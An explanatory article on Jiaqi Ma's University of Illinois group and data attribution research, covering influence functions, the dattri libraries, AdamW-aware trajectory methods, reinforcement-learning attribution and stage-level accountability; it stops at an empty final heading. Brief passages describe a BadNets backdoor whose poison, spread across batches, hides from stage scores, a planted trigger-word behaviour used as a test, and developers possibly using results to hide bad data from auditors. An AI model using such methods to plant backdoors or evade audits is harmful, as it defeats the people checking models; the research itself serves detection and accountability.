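# Jiaqi Ma's research group at the University of Illinois: data attribution, explanation and unlearning

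## The research group and what data attribution measures

Data attribution estimates how much each training example, or group of examples, changed the behaviour of a trained machine-learning model. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers by running the function on examples and correcting its errors a little at a time. Large language models have billions of parameters, and each example slightly changes a great many of them, so no parameter corresponds to a single example. A developer therefore cannot look up the source of a fault in the model, nor can a songwriter look up whether a particular recording influenced a generated tune.

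Jiaqi Ma's group at the School of Information Sciences, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, studies data attribution. Ma is an assistant professor with an affiliate post in computer science. He previously completed a doctorate at the University of Michigan and held a postdoctoral post at Harvard. Many of his earlier papers are about recommender systems or models that learn from networks of linked items. He has also been interested in policy for some years, and the first research question listed on his website is how to turn regulatory principles such as explainability and privacy into working technical methods.

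The group now studies data attribution, the curation of training data (including making synthetic data), and the social uses of both. Those uses are compensating people whose work a model was trained on, and machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The group also writes software, including *dattri*, a library by Deng, Li and colleagues for building and comparing attribution methods.

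In August 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Ma a CAREER award, its grant for early-career faculty, worth $660,307 over five years. The project is called "Data Attribution and Curation for Web-Scale AI Systems". According to the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (*Ma receives NSF CAREER award*), the grant will fund tools that help people decide which data to keep, remove, prioritise or compensate for. It will also support open-source software, conference tutorials, course modules and research places for students, including some not yet at university.

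### The counterfactual behind blame and payment

The group bases its case for accountability on a counterfactual question. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, a joint paper from Harvard, the University of California, Los Angeles and Illinois, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) ask how a model that has succeeded or failed would have behaved if one stage of its training had not occurred. Using a definition from causal inference, they define the effect of the stage as the outcome with it minus the outcome without it. They can observe the first outcome in the trained model, but they have to estimate the second because it never occurred.

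*Computational Copyright* (2023), a paper from the group on music generators, proposes paying royalties for the training content that causally influenced a generated piece. Measuring that influence directly would mean retraining the generator on many subsets of its data, which takes too much computation to be practical. Deletion also involves comparison with a retrained model, since the standard for properly forgetting someone is the model that would have existed without that person's data.

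This account of blame and credit is persuasive but incomplete, because a truthful record can cause a bad prediction even when whoever supplied it did nothing wrong. Measuring each source's effect separately can also miss a joint cause. Suppose two websites carry the same false claim and a model repeats it. If either site is removed, the model still repeats the claim, so each site's separate effect is close to zero, although together they are the cause. Theorists of causal responsibility have long studied such cases, and Zhang and colleagues mention a simple one in which two people throw rocks at a bottle. They add that the formal definitions built for these cases are hard to apply to the training of a deep network. In practice, researchers can instead remove larger units, such as both sites or a whole training stage, or average an example's effect over many different subsets of the data.

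### From retraining to a formula

Leave-one-out retraining answers the counterfactual question for one example directly, by training the model again without that example and measuring what changes. Doing this for every example in a dataset of *n* examples takes *n* further training runs, so researchers want a faster method.

The best-known shortcut is the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. It uses three quantities. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that shows how a quantity such as the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the loss surface curves.

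Now give one training example, *z*, an adjustable extra weight in the average loss. At zero extra weight the model is the one already trained. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that deleting the example corresponds to an extra weight of −1/*n*. The influence function takes the slope of the trained solution at zero and follows that straight line to −1/*n*, with no retraining. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, write the result as

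f(θ′) − f(θ) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here θ is the trained parameters and θ′ is the parameters after retraining without *z*. The function *f* measures the model behaviour being studied, ℓ is the loss, ∇ marks a gradient and H is the Hessian. Reading from the right, the formula starts with the gradient of the loss on *z*, uses H to correct it for curvature, and takes the dot product with the gradient of *f*.

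A model with one parameter makes this concrete. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and let the "model" be their mean, 4, which is the value that minimises the average squared error. Drop the 10 and the mean of the rest is 2.5, a fall of 1.5. For the first-order estimate, *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the influence function of a mean as the observation minus the mean, here 10 − 4 = 6. Removing one number out of five multiplies this by −1/5, so the estimated fall is 6/5 = 1.2. The same sum works for every number in the list:

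| Number removed | Mean of the rest | Actual change | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | +0.75 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 4.25 | +0.25 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

When removing a point changes the mean, the estimate is 80 per cent of the true change, because the formula uses the curvature of all five points while the retrained model has only four. With a million numbers, the same error would be about one part in a million. But the error depends on the share of data removed, so if a fifth of any dataset is removed, the estimate for the mean is again 80 per cent of the true change. This matters for attribution to a whole training stage or a record label's catalogue.

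Researchers usually report the fidelity of an attribution method, meaning its agreement with retraining, as a rank correlation. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 when they agree completely, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In the table, the estimates put the five numbers in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1 even though the sizes are wrong. A perfect score is enough for finding the worst examples in a dataset, but dividing money between creators also requires the right proportions. A uniform error of 20 per cent leaves everybody's share unchanged, but an error that shrinks large effects more than small ones changes the shares, and rank correlation cannot detect it.

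### Why the gap can grow in neural networks

The derivation of the formula requires a strictly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a model that has reached that point. Neural networks meet neither condition. Their loss surfaces have many valleys, and a retrained network may settle in a different one because of its random starting values or the order of its data, rather than because an example was removed. The curvature can also be flat or negative in some directions, and then the inverse of the Hessian is unstable or does not exist. Practitioners fix this by adding a small constant to the Hessian, but the accuracy of the scores then depends on that constant. Developers also often stop training early, to save computation or to improve results on new data, so the loss still has some slope where the derivation assumes none.

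Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, report that influence estimates agree well with leave-one-out retraining in linear models but often poorly in neural networks. They split the discrepancy into five terms and find that the estimates are often a good approximation to the "proximal Bregman response function" instead. This is roughly the change that results from changing one example's weight while keeping the network's other predictions near their original values. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reaches a related conclusion, that the estimates follow the changed parameters only for a limited time and then lose accuracy. They can therefore predict the result of brief further training on a slightly altered loss, but in general not the result of full retraining.

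This may hardly matter to a developer hunting mislabelled examples, and Bae and colleagues argue that the estimates remain useful for that job. It matters a good deal for accountability. If blame or payment depends on what the model would have done without the data, then even a stable estimate is unsuitable if it measures a different hypothetical.

Leave-one-out retraining is itself an imperfect way to check attribution scores. Deng and colleagues cite work showing that a large model trained without one example is often indistinguishable from the original, even after averaging over several random starts. A poor correlation between the scores and the retraining results may therefore reflect noise in the retraining as well as error in the scores.

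### What to attribute, to what, and how

The survey by Deng and colleagues, a working paper with 28 authors at ten universities, organises the field around three questions. *What to attribute* is the model behaviour under study, such as the loss on a test example or the probability of a particular output. *Attribute to what* is the unit of training data, which may be a token (a word or word fragment), an example, a group of examples or an entire source. *How to attribute* is the choice of influence measure. Two attribution scores are comparable only if they concern the same behaviour and use the same unit, and a dispute over who caused an output can arise from the choice of unit as easily as from the mathematics.

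The survey sorts most methods into four families, one of which is influence functions. These require a lot of computation, mainly because of the Hessian, which has *p*² entries for a model with *p* parameters, or a trillion for a network with a million parameters. Much of the research is therefore on approximations that need less computation. TRAK, a popular variant, compresses each gradient by random projection before doing the rest of the calculation. According to the survey, it is unclear whether the scores still approximate leave-one-out retraining after so many simplifications.

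Weighted marginal contributions come from game theory. These methods add an example to many different subsets of the data, record how much it helps each time, and take a weighted average. Data Shapley, the most widely used, is the only rule that satisfies four fairness axioms, including that equally useful examples receive equal value and that the values add up to the worth of the whole dataset. If either of the two websites alone is enough to teach the model the false claim, each makes the whole difference when it is added first and none when it is added second, so Data Shapley gives each half the value, whereas leave-one-out gives both nothing. But an exact calculation needs a model for every possible subset, and sampling schemes still need a number of training runs that grows at least in proportion to the number of examples. Deng and colleagues think the approach is most promising where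 the units are few and large, such as copyright owners.

Methods that use training dynamics rely on the record of a training run. TracIn, the simplest, revisits saved versions of the model and checks whether the gradients of the training example and the test example point the same way. If they do, a training step on the training example also improved the model on the test example. The score adds up these agreements, weighted by the size of the steps. Trajectory-based attribution is more exact. It tracks an example's effect step by step from when the example entered training to the final model. It needs neither a convex loss nor a finished training run, the two assumptions that cause problems for influence functions. But its derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, and developers of language models generally use other optimisers.

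Simulators are attribution methods that fit a second model to predict how the original model's output changes with its training data. In the best-known version, datamodels, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were included. Each example's coefficient is its attribution score. This takes a lot of compute because it requires many training runs, and the linear regression leaves out interactions between examples.

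### Two things that data attribution is not

Explanations by input features trace a model's output to its input rather than to its training data. If a bank's model refuses a loan, a feature explanation might point to the applicant's income, whereas data attribution would point to the past loan records from which the model learned to treat income that way. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats both, along with attribution to a model's internal components, as forms of one problem, because they share techniques such as perturbations and gradients. The answers still have different uses, since an applicant can contest an income figure but only the developer can act on the loan records.

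Searching the training data for similar items is easier to confuse with attribution, and for some purposes it works better. Deng and colleagues report that attribution methods often do worse than BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, at finding the training text that states a fact the model has produced. This is partly because the question and source share a lot of wording in many of the benchmarks. A retraining experiment by Park and colleagues, which the survey recounts, shows the difference between similarity and attribution more clearly. They removed the top items chosen by BM25, by the attribution method TRAK, or by the benchmark's own answer key, and trained the model again. Removing TRAK's choices damaged performance most, even more than removing the passages that stated the facts. The model was small, and the survey finds that influence and factual content agree more closely in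 newer, stronger models. Still, the result suggests that resemblance shouldn't be treated as proof of cause, particularly in copyright disputes, where people usually notice resemblance first.

### Three kinds of evidence

Comparisons with retraining show whether a score predicts the counterfactual change, but they are feasible only for models that can be trained many times. Removal experiments, in which researchers skip a training stage or delete one person's data, show whether acting on an estimate changes the model as expected. Economic models show how payments based on noisy scores would affect creators and developers under stated assumptions. These models should be paired with manipulation tests, which show whether a contributor can raise a payment by tampering with the data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*.

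## Accuracy tests and the dattri software libraries

In 2024 Deng and colleagues released *dattri*, an open-source library for the machine-learning framework PyTorch. Many earlier attribution programs were tied to one model's training code, which made them hard to reuse on another. Checking attribution scores against retraining takes hundreds or thousands of trained models, and few research groups have the computing time, so the team also released models already trained for such checks.

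All the methods in *dattri* share one interface. The user describes the task once, giving the loss function, the model and its saved parameters, then chooses a method and passes in the training and test data. They can then try another method on the same model by changing a few lines of code. The library also has separate functions for calculations that many methods share, which researchers can use to build new methods. One function multiplies the Hessian by a vector without computing the full Hessian, and another compresses gradients by random projection.

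The benchmark covers six combinations of model and dataset, from a linear digit classifier with 7,840 parameters to a music generator with 13.3 million. For the linear classifier and a small neural network, the team trained 5,000 models each, leaving out a different image every time. For every combination, it also trained 100 models on random halves of the data. Fifty of these help to compute attribution scores, and the other 50 are used to test the scores with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The LDS is the rank correlation between the models' actual outputs and the outputs predicted by adding up the scores of the examples in each random half.

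Influence functions did best on the linear classifier, though TRAK came close when averaged over ten or more models. On the small neural network, no method agreed well with leave-one-out retraining, but TRAK averaged over 50 models had the highest LDS. On the three larger networks, the influence functions ran out of time or memory, and only averaged TRAK scored clearly above chance.

All of these models were much smaller than a large language model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *dattri-LLM* that the older library can handle billion-parameter models on a single graphics processor (GPU) if it compresses the gradients, but cannot spread a model with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters over several GPUs. Compression also used to be slow. *GraSS* (2025), a later method from the group, discards most of a gradient's entries before projecting the rest. On an image classifier,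 this took 0.29 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for a standard projection, and the LDS fell only from 0.475 to 0.458.

### Following one removed example through training

Until recently nobody had systematically measured the errors of trajectory-based attribution. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) did so in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, with a narrower target than ordinary leave-one-out retraining. They replay a recorded training run with the same batches in the same order, but leave example *z* out of one update in which it took part, and measure how the final model's loss on a validation example changes. Both runs also share their starting values, so random variation between runs does not hide the effect, but the result applies only to this particular run.

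For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the estimate of that change is

ℓ(v, θ′) − ℓ(v, θ) ≈ ηₛ · ∇ℓ(v, θ)ᵀ · [∏ₜ (I − ηₜHₜ)] · ∇ℓ(z, θₛ)

Here *s* is the step that omits *z*, *v* is the validation example, θ and θ′ are the final parameters with and without *z*, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. From right to left, the formula starts with the gradient of *z* multiplied by ηₛ, which is the difference in parameters caused by omitting *z* at step *s*. Each later step *t* multiplies this difference by I − ηₜHₜ, where I is the identity matrix and Hₜ is the curvature at that step. The dot product with the validation gradient converts the remaining difference in parameters into a difference in loss.

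With one parameter, a curvature of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the effect of the missing update by 0.8, so about 11 per cent remains after ten steps. If the curvature is negative, the factor exceeds one and the effect grows.

### Three sources of error, and AdamW

Deng and colleagues divide the error in such estimates into three kinds. Configuration error arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one used. Algorithm error comes from approximating a curved response with a straight line. System error, which was small in these experiments, comes from rounding and from GPUs that do not repeat a calculation exactly. It also affects the replayed runs.

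The worst configuration error concerns the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Developers train most modern models with AdamW, not SGD. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average of recent gradients, *m*, and another of their squares, *v* (not the validation example). It moves the parameter by roughly the learning rate times *m*/√*v*, so parameters with a history of large gradients take smaller steps. It also shrinks the parameters slightly at each update.

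Under SGD the update is proportional to the gradient, so leaving out *z* amounts to a single small change to the parameters, and the old derivation starts from that change. Under AdamW, leaving out *z* also changes the averages *m* and *v*, which affect later updates. Because AdamW divides the update by the square root of *v*, an average of squared gradients, the response is no longer proportional to the gradient, and no single change to the parameters reproduces the effect of leaving out *z*.

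The new method, AdamW-influence, removes *z*'s share from the gradient itself and then tracks the changes in *m*, *v* and the parameters together through every later update. This roughly triples the main memory and computing requirements. It also rules out random projection, because projection mixes parameters that AdamW scales separately. For the larger models, the team therefore keeps only a random selection of parameters, called a mask, and averages the scores from ten masks.

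The table shows fidelity, measured as the rank correlation with replayed runs, at the highest and lowest learning rates in the paper's main comparison. The team removed training examples one at a time, 200 for each image network and 50 for each language model.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected image network | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
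| Small fully connected image network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Small convolutional image network | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Small convolutional image network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence scores highest in every row, but the percentage gains can mislead. The largest, 500 per cent, is a rise from 0.015 to 0.090 on the convolutional network, which still leaves the ranking close to random. The benefit comes from matching the formula to the optimiser, since the SGD version scored far higher when the team trained the image networks with SGD instead (for example, 0.707 against 0.047 on the fully connected network at 10⁻³).

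The remaining error depends mainly on the learning rate and on how much training follows the removal. At each step, the method assumes the altered run responds as the original would to a tiny change. A larger learning rate moves the altered run further from the point where this assumption holds, and each additional step adds error.

The two factors combine in the GPT-2 results. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, going from 48 updates to 96 cut fidelity from 0.672 to 0.327, whereas at 10⁻⁵ the same change only lowered it from 0.810 to 0.785. These runs are very short, so a developer who trains for thousands of updates at ordinary learning rates should not expect the 0.84 in the table.

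Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), who work outside the group, found much the same in *MathaMAGICal* with MAGIC, a method that computes the exact first-order effect by differentiating through every update. On an 86-million-parameter model trained for 30,518 steps, the calculation overflowed, and the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22 after they clipped the extremely large values. On a 152-million-parameter model, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100 steps.

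Rankings of individual text blocks that were accurate for one training run did not hold in another with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser (correlations of 0.09 or less), though patterns across whole families of data did. A single document's measured effect may therefore be an accident of one run, which makes it a weak basis for blaming the document or paying its owner.

To address this, Deng and colleagues propose a practical formula that uses the original run to predict the size of each example's error, without retraining. On the image networks, its ranking of the errors correlated with the true ranking at 0.83 to 0.89. They also suggest looking only a few updates ahead when choosing training data. On digit images, the best horizon rose from 5 updates to 25 as the learning rate fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. In four tests, including two with Llama 3.2-1B, scores computed over short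 horizons matched or beat those computed over the whole run.

### dattri-LLM: speed and fidelity at larger scale

*dattri-LLM*, released in September 2026, is the group's library for large language models. It saves space mainly through how it stores gradients. In a linear layer, a text's gradient is a sum over its tokens, and each token contributes the product of two lists: the inputs to the layer and the gradients at its outputs. The library can keep these lists, called factors, or multiply them out into the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full gradient has about 16.8 million entries, while the factors for a 128-token text have about a million. For texts longer than 2,048 tokens, the full gradient takes less space.

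A similar choice affects computing time. Comparing two texts through their factors means comparing every token in one with every token in the other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text length. Building the full gradients takes more computation at the start but makes each later comparison fast. For each layer and operation, the library estimates how many arithmetic steps each method would take and uses the one that needs fewer. Both methods are exact, so the choice does not affect the scores apart from rounding.

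The library also works with existing training programs. The user encloses the training command in a short block of code, and the library records the factors while PyTorch computes its gradients as usual. Liu and colleagues used it this way with the unmodified trainer for OLMo, an open language model.

*dattri-LLM* processed on average 3.2 times as many training sequences per second as the fastest rival library on the same hardware and workload. Part of its lead on curvature-based methods comes from compression that some rivals do not offer. *dattri-LLM* also ran three attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs. At the largest size, the fastest method, a plain dot product of gradients, processed 6.9 sequences per second, each 512 tokens long. At this rate, the four GPUs would need about nine years to score a trillion tokens of training text.

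Liu and colleagues tested fidelity only on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They trained each of three models for 16 updates on 512 short texts, then replayed the run 50 times, removing a different text each time.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all parameters | 0.845 | out of memory | out of memory |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | out of memory | out of memory |
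| AdamW-influence, masks of 8,192 per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 |

The scores of 0.845 and 0.833 are best read as a tie, since the test used only 50 removals and one training run per model. Masking looks worthwhile, since it cut attribution time on GPT-2 from 1,137 seconds to 28.

The speed results at 110 billion parameters don't show whether the methods are accurate at that size, because nobody removed data and retrained the model. The timed methods included compressed EK-FAC, an influence function with a simplified Hessian, but not AdamW-influence. Compressed EK-FAC's fidelity is lowest on the largest of the three models in the table. The models come from different families, so size may not be the only reason, but the trend doesn't support assuming that accuracy is maintained in larger models.

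### Attribution against simpler methods

A developer may care less about fidelity than about whether attribution does a task better than a method that needs less compute. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon, Michigan and Illinois co-authored by Ma, compared attribution methods with such alternatives on three tasks. No method performed best on all three.

When used to choose pretraining data for a one-billion-parameter model, every method beat random choice, but by about a percentage point at most. At the later of two training stages, selections by a simple classifier that rates how educational a text is gave the best average accuracy, 50.6 per cent. Random choice gave 49.8 per cent, and gradient similarity gave 50.3 per cent with roughly ten times as much computation as the classifier. For fine-tuning on specific tasks, comparing the model's internal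 representations of texts also worked better overall than comparing gradients.

The second task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Jiao and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. LESS, a gradient method, scored 0.627 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its score fell to 0.372 when the harmless data included safe refusals of toxic requests, because it often misclassified the refusals as unsafe. The score of WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier, barely changed (0.827 to 0.817). The test with refusals is more realistic because developers commonly train on them, and WildGuard is clearly the better tool in that setting.

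Attribution did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues swapped names in the evidence, for instance Google for Microsoft, so that keyword search would no longer benefit from shared wording. On a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, LESS found 50 per cent of the supporting texts in its top 50 results, against 31 per cent for keyword search. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, the best gradient method and the comparison of internal representations each found about 63 per cent. Attribution seems most worth the computation when the training text that influenced an output does not resemble it.

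### Online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, a model generates outputs, receives rewards for them, updates its parameters and repeats. An example therefore affects the model directly and also changes the data the model later produces. Methods built for a fixed dataset do not account for this second effect.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the group with Stanford co-authors, deals with the problem by working on one round at a time. Within a round of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the data are fixed. The method scores each record by the dot product of its gradient with that of a target, such as the probability of an action or a stand-in for total reward. The most harmful records tended to have wrong advantage estimates, meaning the algorithm had misjudged how much better an action was than the average.

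Discarding harmful records before each update let the model match standard training in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds on a set of games and control tasks. In training a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, it cut the running time to about a quarter. Removing records at random made training worse on the games and control tasks, so the scores carry some information. But faster training does not prove that the scores identify the right records, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation. The scores also use the SGD formula, although the models were trained with Adam, a close relative of AdamW.

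In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, independent researcher Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution methods directly with the evaluation tool BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the code word "QZXBT". After a short supervised warm-up, some early outputs containing the code word earned a bonus reward. A good attribution method should identify those outputs. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the outputs that earned the bonus and retraining weakened the behaviour on all three random seeds, while removing random outputs had no effect.

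Much of the attribution methods' apparent success came from confounds. The methods found the rewarded outputs at more than four times the chance rate, but so did ranking by gradient size alone, which ignores the behaviour. On two of three seeds, gradient size did at least as well as the best method. This happened because GRPO, the training algorithm, compares outputs in small groups, and a group whose rewards are all equal contributes nothing to training. The bonus made rewards unequal, so large gradients marked the steps where learning took place.

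Within those steps every method performed at chance, partly because all outputs in a step shared one gradient. When Nautiyal computed a gradient for each output, the model's fluency predicted the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method. After a correction for fluency, the results varied between seeds and even between fresh samples from the same model.

This experiment tests gradient methods related to that of Hu and colleagues, but not their method itself. It uses GRPO, whereas theirs uses PPO and scores records by their effect within a round. Their work appears only as a "local-buffer" baseline, which selects outputs from late in training. The rewarded outputs all came early, so this baseline had to score zero. The warning about gradient size still applies to their method, because its score is a dot product and grows with the size of the gradient. A filter based on gradient size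 alone would be a useful control for their training gains.

*RL-IF* (2026) provides the counterfactual target that the one-round method lacks. It defines a record's influence by what changes over several rounds when the record is left out. The estimate has two parts, an optimisation effect through the parameters and a sampling effect through the data the model later collects.

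## Finding the responsible training stage and deleting personal data

Developers usually train a modern model in stages, such as pretraining on general data, fine-tuning for a task and alignment with human preferences. Different teams or companies may run different stages, so a developer who finds a fault often wants to know which stage introduced it before looking at single examples. Zhang and colleagues call this problem accountability attribution. They write the effect of a stage *S* as

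τ = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ₋ₛ)

Here θ denotes the final parameters, θ₋ₛ denotes the parameters that the same training would have produced with the updates in *S* skipped, and γ measures performance on a test input *x*. In the experiments, γ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a chosen label. A positive effect means that the stage helped if the label is correct, or that it strengthened an unwanted habit if the label stands for one.

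### Carrying an update forward

The estimator is a form of trajectory-based attribution, written for SGD with momentum and weight decay. With momentum, the optimiser keeps a velocity, a decaying sum of past gradients, and moves the parameters in proportion to it. For each update in the stage, the method starts with the exact difference that the update made to the parameters (Δθ) and the velocity (Δv). Each later step then changes these differences to

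Δv′ = (H + λI)Δθ + μΔv

Δθ′ = Δθ − ηΔv′

where *H* is the curvature at that step, η the learning rate, μ the momentum and λ the weight decay. At the end of training, the dot product of Δθ with the gradient of γ gives the effect of that one update, and the score for the stage is the sum over its updates. The costly part of the calculation does not involve *x* or γ, so an auditor can do it once and then ask about many different behaviours.

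Momentum can make an update's effect grow before it fades, because the update also changes the velocity. In the earlier one-parameter example, with a curvature of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step of plain SGD shrank the effect to 0.8 of its previous size. With a momentum of 0.9, no weight decay and zero velocity before the update, the effect grows to 1.7 times its original size after one step and about twice after two.

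Adding up the separate effects of a stage's steps can badly understate the effect of the whole stage. Suppose a stage consists of ten steps of plain SGD towards the bottom of the same bowl. Together they cover 89 per cent of the distance. Any nine of them would cover 87 per cent, so each step has a separate effect of less than 3 per cent, and the ten effects add up to only 27 per cent. Zhang and colleagues define the score as this sum of separate effects. In the proof of their error bound, they use a slightly different estimate, which adds up the stage's updates first and carries the total forward. That estimate would be exactly right here.

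### Comparison with retraining

To check the scores, Zhang and colleagues retrained models with one stage skipped, starting the next stage from the last checkpoint before the skipped one. For each stage, they correlated the estimated and actual effects across test examples. As a baseline, they adapted DVEmb, which scores single training examples and assumes plain SGD, by summing its scores over the stage.

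On handwritten digits the two methods performed almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.946 for the new score and 0.942 for DVEmb. In one of these tests, the team trained a small network on images with no 4s, then inserted a single 4 at step 30. The new method gave this step the highest score for recognising 4s, a slightly negative score for 9s, which look like 4s, and a score near zero for 2s.

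In three harder tests on real data, separate models learned to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits (CelebA), detect toxic comments (CivilComments) and spot enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The X-ray model had one training stage each for American, Spanish and Vietnamese patients.

| Dataset | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | New score | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
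| CelebA | Adapted DVEmb | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| CivilComments | New score | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CivilComments | Adapted DVEmb | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | New score | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Chest X-rays | Adapted DVEmb | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The new score did better in every comparison but one of the nine, the first X-ray stage. On CelebA its accuracy rose with each stage, as one would expect if errors build up over later training. The X-ray results do not fit this pattern, since the last stage has the lowest correlation.

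These correlations show that the method can identify which test examples a stage affected most. The team calculated each correlation within a single stage, so the results do not show whether the method ranks the stages correctly, which a developer needs to know to find the stage that caused a fault. The ten-step example suggests that the method might understate the effects of long stages more than those of short ones, and the table would not reveal this error.

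### Skipping the stages behind a spurious cue

A second experiment is closer to practical use. In CelebA, blond hair correlates with gender, so a model may learn to use gender as a shortcut. In CivilComments, words for religious or racial identity correlate with toxicity. Zhang and colleagues trained each model normally, divided the training into ten stages and scored each stage by how much it helped the model predict the unwanted cue. Then they retrained without the stages with the most extreme scores.

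On CelebA, skipping the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, which made the label about 11 per cent less probable on a typical image. Skipping the lowest-scoring stage raised the log-likelihood by 0.086. On the comments, skipping the top three stages also lowered the label's log-likelihood, and skipping the bottom two raised it.

The increases are more convincing than the decreases. Eight of the ten stages on CivilComments had positive scores, so skipping any three at random would probably also have weakened the cue, simply because the model had less training. Less training does not explain why the cue became stronger when the team skipped the stages with negative scores. A comparison with randomly chosen stages would have shown how much the scores help in choosing which stages to skip. The paper also does not report how skipping stages affected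 the intended task, which a developer would need to know before using this method to repair a model.

### Where the method becomes unreliable

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of their estimate. This limit grows with the square of the total size of the stage's updates, and exponentially with the learning rate, the instability of training and the number of steps after the stage begins. If the exponent grows by 0.001 per step, the limit rises 2.7-fold over 1,000 steps but about 22,000-fold over 10,000. The real error may be far smaller, but the guarantee is weakest for pretraining, the stage people may most want to ask about, because it comes first and usually makes the most updates.

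The method also needs a full record of the training run, including gradients, optimiser states and settings. An outside auditor can't create this record afterwards, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that saved checkpoints might be enough to reconstruct it approximately. Keeping the record made training three to six times slower on image networks, but only 1.1 to 1.2 times slower when the team fine-tuned small add-on layers in a language model. The largest language model in these timing tests had 410 million parameters, of which fewer than a million were trainable. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method can be used on large models, and the mismatch with AdamW is a further obstacle.

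An attacker can also spread poisoned examples across training batches. The team poisoned an image classifier with BadNets, an attack that stamps a small pattern on some training images so that the model learns to assign the attacker's label to any image with that pattern. The scores clearly separated clean batches from poisoned ones when each batch was entirely one or the other, but the separation disappeared when every batch contained some poison. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues recommend methods that score single examples.

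### From cause to responsibility

Even a perfect estimate would not settle who is at fault. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the scores as "definitive evidence of individual fault", because a stage may reflect other people's earlier choices about data collection, labelling and infrastructure. For example, if a fine-tuning team faithfully used labels that a supplier got wrong, the effect would come from the fine-tuning stage even though the supplier would be mostly to blame.

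Courts also tend to use a different counterfactual. In a negligence case, they usually ask what would have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care, not if it had skipped fine-tuning. A stage that includes a careless decision may well have a positive effect overall. Answering the court's question would mean estimating the effect of a more careful version of the stage, which the method was not designed to do.

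Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the scores as one part of a wider audit. They warn that a developer could disclose only the favourable results, or use the results to learn how to hide bad training data from an auditor. This advice seems right, and it implies that the auditor, not the developer, should choose which behaviours to test.

### Filtering unsafe examples

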